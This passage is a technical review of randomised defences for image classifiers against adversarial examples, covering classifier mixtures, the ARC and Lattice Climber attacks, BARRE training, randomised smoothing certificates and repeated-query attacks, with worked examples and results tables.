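The average, 1/4, is the risk of the mixture. The better rule has zero risk, but its positive region is a wedge between two lines, so it is not linear and lies outside the defender's original family of classifiers.

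The theorem also applies to the example by Meunier and colleagues. Predicting "positive" only when both classifiers do gives a classifier that always predicts "negative", and its risk is ½, compared with ¾ for the mixture. The mixture is therefore the defender's best choice only if the defender is limited to the original two classifiers.

When the members have equal probabilities, each threshold rule is a vote that outputs "positive" if at least k of the M members do. Randomising cannot help if the original family contains every classifier formed by combining its members with "either" and "both" rules. The set of all possible classifiers has this property, but the set of linear classifiers does not. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not either, since combining two of them usually takes a larger network. The practical reason to use a two-class mixture is therefore that it takes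 less computation. The deterministic vote is at least as robust with the right threshold, but it has to run every member on every query.

### Three or more classes

The threshold argument fails with three classes because a threshold no longer always picks out a single class. If a mixture gives two classes probability ½ each at some point and the third zero, then both of those classes exceed any threshold below ½, and no class exceeds a threshold of ½ or more.

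Gnecco Heredia and colleagues illustrate this with another group's earlier example, in which three equally common inputs belong to three different classes. The attacker's allowed regions around the inputs overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three. For instance, the inputs could be the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.1.

A deterministic classifier can protect only one of these three inputs, so its lowest possible risk is 2/3. To protect the first, it must output "class 1" everywhere in that input's region, including the overlaps with the other two. The attacker can then move each of the other inputs into the part of its region that overlaps the first, where "class 1" is wrong.

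A randomised classifier can choose between the two competing classes with equal probability in each overlap. It then classifies every input correctly at least half the time, and the risk falls to 1/2. This classifier is an even mixture of six deterministic ones, one for each order of priority among the classes. Four of the six are vulnerable at any given input, but one perturbation can fool only three, so the gap between their average risk and the mixture's risk is 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6.

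The advantage grows with the number of classes. Suppose ten inputs from ten classes are all the same distance apart, which is possible in nine or more dimensions, and their regions again overlap only in pairs. A deterministic classifier still protects only one input, so its risk is 9/10, while the randomised classifier's risk is still 1/2.

In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) study such conflicts for any distribution made of separate points. They recast the defender's task as set packing, the standard problem of choosing the most valuable collection of items that do not conflict. They identify three structural conditions that the data must satisfy for randomisation to help, and construct distributions on which randomisation significantly lowers the best possible risk.

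Image datasets may not satisfy these conditions. Two inputs conflict only if they belong to different classes and lie within twice the budget of each other. People can still recognise most photographs after a change of 8/255 per value, which suggests that conflicts are rare at the usual budgets. If so, any benefit of mixing image classifiers comes mainly from the limits of the individual networks, as in the linear example.

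### Boosted adversarial training and its collapse

Pinot and colleagues used their argument to design a training method called boosted adversarial training (BAT). They trained one network by adversarial training, then attacked it and trained a second network in the ordinary way on the resulting images. The mixture in their main results used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

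On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under 100-step PGD, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. The attack averaged over the mixture's two members using their exact probabilities, so it had no sampling noise.

A calculation casts doubt on the CIFAR-10 figure. An attacker can ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, it classifies 42% of the attacked images correctly. Even if the second network is always right, the mixture's accuracy is then at most 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 = 0.536. The averaging attack was therefore weaker than an attack on the first network alone.

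Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, confirmed the problem with ARC, an attack designed for randomised ensembles. They trained their own BAT mixtures and chose the probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under the averaging attack, about 0.9 for the first network. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | First network alone, PGD | Mixture, averaging PGD | Mixture, ARC |
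|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

ARC removed the mixture's whole advantage. The table makes the mixture look slightly worse relative to the single network than it is, because the first column uses a different attack. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of choosing each network and used ARC throughout, accuracy was highest when the first network was always chosen.

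The condition for two members explains this. The second network was not adversarially trained, and Dbouk and Shanbhag put its adversarial risk at 1. The mixture's risk then cannot fall below ½ unless the first network's risk is already below ½. The first network's robust accuracy was 0.42, so the mixture could not have reached 0.55.

### Why averaging fails

In the opening example, a random start would rescue an attack on the average cross-entropy loss, because that loss rises in both directions away from u = 0. With more input values, even the exact maximum of the average loss can be a poor attack. Suppose the attacker starts at (0, 0) with an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 against an even mixture of

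f₁ = 1 − 0.6a − 0.8b and f₂ = 1 + 0.6a − 0.8b,

where a negative score is an error.

| End point | f₁ | f₂ | Average loss | Members fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.1) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.635 | none |
| (0.66, 0.88) | −0.10 | 0.69 | 0.575 | f₁ |

The first point has the highest average loss within the budget, but it fools neither member. An attack that averages gradients moves in a direction between the two boundaries and stops before reaching either. Restarts don't help because they lead to the same point.

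Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same pattern on their ResNet-20 mixture. Accuracy under averaging PGD was 61.10% from the original image, 62.80% from a random start and 62.95% with ten restarts. The extra runs were meant to find a higher average loss, which did not produce more errors. Perdomo and Singer (2019) had already warned in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* that attacking the average of several classifiers can be arbitrarily ineffective.

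### How ARC and Lattice Climber choose members to fool

ARC works on the members one at a time, starting with the most probable. For linear classifiers with two classes, it treats each member as follows:

1. Use the minimum-norm formula to find the distance to the member's boundary and the direction that reaches it soonest.
2. Add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to fool this member, if the budget allows it, and rescale the result to the full budget.
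3. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the mixture's expected accuracy.

In the two-value example, ARC first moves to (0.66, 0.88), which fools f₁. It then tries about (−0.54, 0.96), which fools f₂ but no longer fools f₁. Either way, the mixture is wrong half the time.

For neural networks, ARC uses local linear approximations, as DeepFool does, and applies the same procedure to them repeatedly in small steps. With many classes, searching only a few of the nearest boundaries saves most of the computation.

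Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for two-class linear members that all start out correct, ARC fools at least one whenever that is possible. Averaging PGD has no such guarantee. But the proof does not show that ARC fools as many members as it could. With a budget of 1.3 in the same example, the point (0, 1.3) fools both members, giving each a score of −0.04. One pass of ARC ends at about (−0.35, 1.25), where f₂ is wrong but f₁ is still right, because ARC moved further towards f₂'s boundary than it needed to. The averaging attack is stronger here, so an evaluator should run both attacks.

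Finding the best perturbation is a combinatorial problem. The attacker must consider which of the 2^M subsets of M classifiers a single perturbation can fool, and find the one most likely to include the chosen classifier. Perdomo and Singer study an attacker who can choose perturbations at random and wants to limit the accuracy of every classifier in a set. They show that computing the best attack of this kind is NP-hard in general, even for two-class linear classifiers, when the number of classifiers grows with the dimension of the data.

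An attack on a mixture can therefore fail in two ways. It can miss every member when some are vulnerable, as averaging did with a budget of 1.1, or it can fool only a subset that it could have enlarged, as ARC did with 1.3. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) proposes that an attack should have two properties, effectiveness and maximality, whose names suggest that they rule out the first and second failures respectively. It shows that existing attacks lack at least one of these properties.

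Their own attack is named after the lattice that the subsets form when ordered by inclusion, with single members near the bottom and the full ensemble at the top. The attack climbs this lattice by starting from a subset that one perturbation can fool and trying to add members without losing those already fooled. With a budget of 1.3, it would begin with f₁ or f₂ and then look for a point that fools both. An earlier version, *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023), gives theoretical guarantees for two-class linear classifiers. Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

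Ensemble members that resist each other's perturbations may still share a weakness. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three CIFAR-10 networks trained with DVERGE, a method that makes the members of an ensemble vulnerable to different perturbations. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on images attacked through another member. An even mixture of the three had 43.36% accuracy under averaging PGD but only 14.88% under ARC, which means that on average about 2.6 of the three members were wrong on each image attacked with ARC. Perturbations that fooled several members at once were common, but the attacks on single members were not designed to find them.

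### Training members to work together

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, to avoid the faults of BAT. It trains the first member by ordinary adversarial training. Each later member starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial images made to fool the whole mixture, including itself. This keeps the new member reasonably robust and makes it more likely to fail on different perturbations from the others. BARRE also recalculates the best probabilities for choosing each member during training.

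The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under ARC at 8/255. The middle column is for mixtures of networks adversarially trained separately from different random starting weights.

| Network | Single network | Independently trained mixture | BARRE mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 members | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 members | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18, 4 members | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

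These mixtures improve on a single network of the same size, but most of the improvement comes from mixing any robust networks. BARRE's special training adds 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

BARRE's main advantage is that it uses less computation per query. A deterministic ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks trained with MRBoost had almost the same robust accuracy (52.15% compared with BARRE's 52.13%) but took four times as much computation per query. The mixture of five ResNet-20 networks came within 1.4 points of a single ResNet-18's robust accuracy with about a fourteenth of the computation, although its accuracy without an attack was lower (76.28% compared with 80.96%). The defender still has to train and store every network in the mixture.

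Two equally robust members could at best halve the risk, but adding a second ResNet-20 lowered it only from 58.0% to 55.6%. If the second network was as robust as the first, the formula for two members gives a P of about 5%. On the other 95% of images, either one perturbation fooled both networks or at least one network withstood the attack. These figures may overstate the benefit, because ARC can miss perturbations that fool both members.

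## Voting over noisy copies, and repeated attempts

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Unlike the other randomised defences, it lets the defender compute a radius around each input within which no ℓ2 perturbation changes the answer. These radii give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives only an upper bound, and they can be computed even for networks far too large for exact solvers.

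*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard analysis. Two other groups had already proved robustness guarantees for smoothing, but with smaller radii. The method works with any base classifier f. The defender adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every input value, and f classifies the result. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give under this noise.

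The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5 and 3,072 input values, its ℓ2 length is about 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28, while the guaranteed radii are mostly below 3.

### From votes to a radius

Suppose f returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least p > ½. An attacker who adds δ to the input moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. The defender needs to know how much this can lower the probability of A.

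Cohen and colleagues answer this by finding the worst possible f. A noisy input z has one probability density when the noise is centred on x and another when it is centred on x + δ. The second divided by the first is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²)),

which grows as z moves in the direction of δ. The worst f answers A where this ratio is lowest, because those inputs contribute most to p relative to their probability after the attack. If f answered A in a region with a high ratio and not in an equally probable region with a low one, swapping the two answers would leave p unchanged and make the attack more effective. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

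The worst f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. Measured along δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x for A to have probability p. (Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ.) Moving the input a distance ‖δ‖₂ towards that boundary lowers the probability of A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is less than

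R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The radius is 0.25σ for p = 0.6, 1.28σ for p = 0.9 and 2.33σ for p = 0.99. The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design, including a randomised one.

The running example, the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), can be used to check this. Its score at the input (2, 1) is 8, so the boundary is 8/5 = 1.6 away. Noise with σ = 1 changes the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation ‖w‖₂ = 5, so the score stays positive with probability p = Φ(1.6) ≈ 0.945. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) = 1.6, exactly the size of the smallest successful perturbation. The radius here is the same for any σ. With σ = 2, for example, p falls to Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.788, but the radius is still 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

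### Counting the votes

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α = 0.001.
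4. If the bound is above ½, return the candidate class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because a class may win the first vote partly by luck, and reusing the same copies would then tend to overstate how often the classifier picks it.

In the linear example, about 94,500 of 100,000 copies would vote for the correct class. The confidence bound on that share would be about 0.943, which gives a radius of 1.58, slightly below the true 1.6. With only 1,000 copies, the radius would be about 1.4.

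Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies give the same answer, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), so no input can get a radius above σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p if all agree | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

The defender needs far fewer noisy copies to predict a class than to certify a radius. To predict, the defender compares the votes for the two leading classes and abstains unless the lead is too large to attribute to chance. With 100 votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, the winner needs at least 67. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the defender abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstention much more common by moving the input, within the certified radius, to a point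 where the vote is nearly tied.

The guarantee is statistical, so a small share of certificates may be wrong, however many noisy copies are used. *LipNeXt* (2026), which proposes networks with deterministic guarantees, argues that even an error rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it requires many more copies. The second claim seems overstated. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it.

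### Why the radius is usually too small

The formula gives the largest radius that anyone can prove from p alone. For any perturbation longer than this radius, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier with the same p for which the attack succeeds. That classifier is linear, and all its errors lie in the direction of the attack. A neural network's errors under noise usually lie in many directions, and most of them don't help an attacker who moves in only one.

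Suppose f takes one input value and is correct when that value is between −2 and 2. With x = 0 and σ = 1, f classifies a noisy copy correctly with probability p = 0.954, so the certified radius is 1.69. The smoothed classifier is correct up to a distance of almost exactly 2. The certified radius is smaller because half the errors that lowered p come from copies below −2, which become rarer as the attacker increases x.

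The gap can grow with the number of input values. If there are 100 values and f is correct only when all of them are between −3 and 3, then p is 0.763 and the certified radius is 0.72. An attacker who changes a single value would have to move it by about 2.6.

### The cost in accuracy and computation

The base classifier has to be trained to recognise images under heavy noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier CIFAR-10 results for uniform noise, which gives guarantees in ℓ1 instead of ℓ2. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, smoothing certified 69.8% of images when the network had trained on noisy images, but only 10.2% after ordinary training, about the same as the 10% a classifier would score by giving every image the same answer.

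Even when a classifier is trained on noisy images, adding more noise lowers its accuracy. The table gives the best ImageNet results from Cohen and colleagues at three radii. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one listed.

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
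| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

Within an ℓ2 radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by eight brightness levels each.

Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certification nearly ten times faster, using a local linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of the noise. The approximation isn't exact for a neural network, so the guarantee depends on how well the method accounts for the error.

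### Current certified results

Newer systems clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labels it. The proof still applies because the diffusion model and the classifier together count as the base classifier f. Unlike DiffPure, these systems vote over many copies and provide a guaranteed radius.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) also choose the noise level separately for each image, since a small σ gives better accuracy at small radii and a large σ is necessary for large ones. The original proof requires the same σ at x and x + δ, but an attacker who changes the image could also change the chosen σ. They therefore use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that its choice stays the same for nearby images. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii.

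Their ImageNet results use 10,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. The first two rows use a fixed σ, while Multiscale, an earlier method, adapts the noise to the image.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
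| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Certified accuracy has risen from 49% in 2019 to 64.4% at a radius of 0.5, and from 37% to 52.4% at a radius of 1.0. The improvement comes from the denoiser and larger classifiers, not from adapting the noise.

Sun and colleagues emphasise that dual smoothing beats Multiscale at most radii, but a fixed σ of 0.5 beats dual smoothing at every radius in the table except 2.0. The fixed σ scores zero there because 10,000 copies cannot certify a radius above 3.20 × 0.5 = 1.60. On CIFAR-10, a fixed σ of 0.5 also did better than dual smoothing at radii of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25. Dual smoothing is therefore useful mainly to a defender who wants some guarantees at large radii without the low accuracy of σ = 1 at small ones. It took 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on a recent graphics card, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

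### Why ℓ2 guarantees say little about ℓ∞ attacks

Gaussian smoothing is much weaker against ℓ∞ attacks. If only p is known, the perturbations it provably resists form exactly an ℓ2 ball. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a guarantee against all such changes requires an ℓ2 radius of at least 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, the best CIFAR-10 system tested by Sun and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 8.83%. The leading adversarially trained network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, although that figure is an upper bound from attacks, not a guarantee.

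On ImageNet, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 length of about 6.1 for 224×224 images, three times the largest radius in the table above.

Higher resolution increases the ℓ2 radius a defender can certify, but not the ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise. If each pixel of a 56×56 image becomes a 4×4 block, averaging the block divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so the defender can use four times the σ and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. But the ℓ2 length of a fixed ℓ∞ change also quadruples, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius stays the same.

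### Repeated attempts

If a classifier draws fresh randomness for every query, an attacker can submit the same input again. A classifier that labels an input correctly with probability 0.99 labels it correctly on all of 100 independent queries with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The attacker needs only a way to tell when an attempt has succeeded, not gradients or a new perturbation.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, compare such a classifier with a deterministic version that draws its noise once and reuses it for every query. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised version is correct on input x. The chance that it is correct N times in a row is p(x)^N. The deterministic version gives the same answer every time, and the probability that its one noise draw was a good one for x is p(x). Averaging over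 the inputs gives

average of p(x)^N ≤ average of p(x) = expected accuracy with fixed noise.

The inequality is strict if N is at least 2 and some p(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose three inputs have p = 1, 0.9 and 0.5. Fixed noise gives an expected accuracy of 80%, however often the attacker tries. With fresh noise on each attempt, the average chance of surviving all ten attempts is (1 + 0.349 + 0.001)/3 = 45%.

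Lucas and colleagues state the inequality for each input separately, and in that form it is false. Fixing the noise improves the average, but if the fixed noise happens to be bad for the second input, the deterministic version is always wrong on that input, while the randomised version still survives ten attempts with probability 0.349.

They tested this on smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, splitting the results into groups, and counting each group's most common answer as one prediction. Repeated queries made randomised smoothing less accurate than the fixed-noise version at every group size tested, including 100.

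Voting over more copies quickly reduces the problem. If each copy is correct with probability 0.6, the majority of 101 copies is correct about 98% of the time, so 100 attempts will probably include at least one error. With 1,001 copies, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in a billion. Inputs where the vote is close to a tie remain at risk.

Abstention helps with those inputs too, but the experiment used a plain vote that always gave an answer. Under the rule from Cohen and colleagues with α = 0.001, each query has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a class other than the true winner. If the true winner is correct, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 100 attempts is at most 9.5%. On close votes, most attempts would end in abstention.

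### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

Lucas and colleagues also ran PGD attacks on randomised and fixed-noise versions of three published defences. For smoothing, the two versions had almost the same robust accuracy once the vote included about five noisy copies. They conclude that smoothing's measured robustness comes from combining several answers rather than from unpredictable noise. The second defence adds noise once, then uses a deterministic process to move the image towards more typical ones. Its two versions had nearly the same robust accuracy even with a single copy.

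The third was DiffPure, and here the noise mattered more:

| Noise in DiffPure | Robust accuracy under Auto-PGD |
|---|---|
| One fixed pattern | 67% |
| Two patterns in turn | 83% |
| Fresh noise for every query | 88% |

Using three patterns in turn worked as well as using fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasise that the deterministic version keeps 76% of the original's robust accuracy, so most of that accuracy must come from the denoising.

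The 21-point difference has two possible explanations. Perturbations tuned to one noise pattern may fail under others, in which case fresh noise gives real protection against a single attempt. Or fresh noise may have made the attack worse at finding perturbations that work under most patterns. Taking the perturbations found against the fixed-noise version and testing them on DiffPure with fresh noise would help distinguish the two.

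Deterministic defences are also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues pick one to six directions in the input space, check a grid of points along them, and compare the results with PGD restricted to the same directions. On an undefended network, PGD with ten restarts found every input that any method had shown to be vulnerable. On a network defended with k-winners-take-all, PGD found 86% of such inputs and the grid found 95%, which is a sign of gradient masking. The grid covers a tiny part of the space, so it can expose a weak attack but cannot show that a network is robust. If the defence added fresh noise to each query, the same check would require many queries at each grid point.

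### Average error or one success

Whether repeated attempts matter depends on the attacker's goal. Work on randomised classifiers often measures average error, the probability that a single query to the classifier goes wrong. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, define adversarial risk this way. They study a classifier that answers from one noisy copy, and prove that a perturbation of ℓ2 length r raises its error probability by at most

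2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1.

With r = σ = 0.5, the increase is at most 0.38. Reported CIFAR-10 networks have more than 82% accuracy without an attack and a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

That guarantee could hold even if each image were classified correctly only 45% of the time. An attacker with ten attempts per image would then fool the classifier at least once on more than 99.9% of images. A certified accuracy of 45% from smoothing is much stronger, because it means that for 45% of images the majority answer is right under every allowed perturbation.

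Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, define the attack as a game in which the attacker may submit only one altered version of each image, so that resubmitting the same success does not count twice. This rule is reasonable for comparing attacks, but a spammer can send the same message a thousand times. Average error is the right measure when an attempt takes substantial resources or a failure alerts the defender, but if attempts take few resources and a single success is enough, the right measure is the chance of at least one success.

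Fixing the noise doesn't fully protect against a persistent attacker either. An attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same message, but can submit slightly different ones. If 100 different messages each have an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 63%, the same as with fresh noise. A message that gets through once will also keep getting through, and the attacker can share it with others.

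### When the attacker knows the noise

A fixed noise pattern is also a problem if the attacker learns it. Suppose the base classifier is wrong only in small pockets that fresh noise hits 1% of the time. An attacker who knows the noise vector e can choose δ so that x + δ + e lands in a nearby pocket, and the attack then succeeds every time. Sharad and colleagues therefore require the seed for their random noise to be unpredictable.

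Lucas and colleagues accept that smoothing loses its certificate when the attacker knows the noise. The confidence bound assumes that the noise is independent of the input, but the attacker has chosen the input to suit the noise. In their experiments, knowing the noise did not help attackers when the vote included at least five copies. One likely reason is that a single perturbation must then push most copies into pockets of error at once. But they tested only PGD, so a stronger attack might make better use of the known noise.

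### How many fixed patterns are enough

If the vote includes enough patterns, the defender can reveal all of them. In *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) draw t random settings in advance and always return the majority answer over them. Their theorem covers a finite set of allowed perturbed inputs, which is realistic for images with whole-number brightness levels.

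Take one perturbed input on which the randomised classifier is wrong with probability at most ½ − η. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, most of the t settings are wrong with probability at most e^(−2η²t). If the attacker can choose among K perturbed inputs, the probability that the vote fails on any of them is at most K·e^(−2η²t). This covers every choice at once, so it holds even if the attacker sees the settings first. Ahmadi and colleagues use

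t = (100/η²) · log(K/δ),

where δ is here the allowed probability of failure, not a perturbation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's adversarial risk is then at most δ plus the share of inputs whose worst-case error probability is at least ½ − η.

The number of settings grows only with the logarithm of K, but K is about 10³⁷⁸⁰ for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, so its natural logarithm is about 8,700. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 87 million settings. The same argument seems to work with a factor of 1 in place of the formula's 100, but that still leaves about 870,000 passes through the network per query.

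Voting makes the randomised classifier always right on an input that it got right 60% of the time under the worst perturbation, but may make it always wrong on one that it got right 40% of the time. The vote can therefore have a higher average error than the randomised classifier. If the randomised classifier's adversarial risk is 0.2 and η = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the vote's risk is at most 0.51. For two-class randomised ensembles, by contrast, some threshold always does at least as well as the mixture, though that threshold need not be one half.

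In practice, Ahmadi and colleagues used far fewer settings. They started from a defence that redraws some of a network's first-layer filters for every query. They then trained 11 CIFAR-10 networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and compared their majority vote with a vote over 30 fresh draws from the original defence.

| Attack at 8/255 | 11 fixed networks | 30 fresh draws |
|---|---|---|
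| None | 86.03% | 85.80% |
| FGSM | 66.00% | 64.52% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 63.02% | 62.49% |
| AutoAttack | 66.96% | 65.91% |

The fixed version did slightly better on every test. But it combines 11 separately trained networks, while the original defence has one set of trained weights, so the advantage may come from the larger ensemble and not from fixing the filters.

The robust accuracies are doubtful. Both systems were more accurate under AutoAttack than under 20 steps of PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. They use 18-layer networks trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, yet they appear far more robust than an 18-layer RobustBench network trained with 100 million synthetic images, which scored 58.50%. The attacks probably missed many adversarial perturbations, and a difference of about one percentage point between the two systems is too small to interpret.
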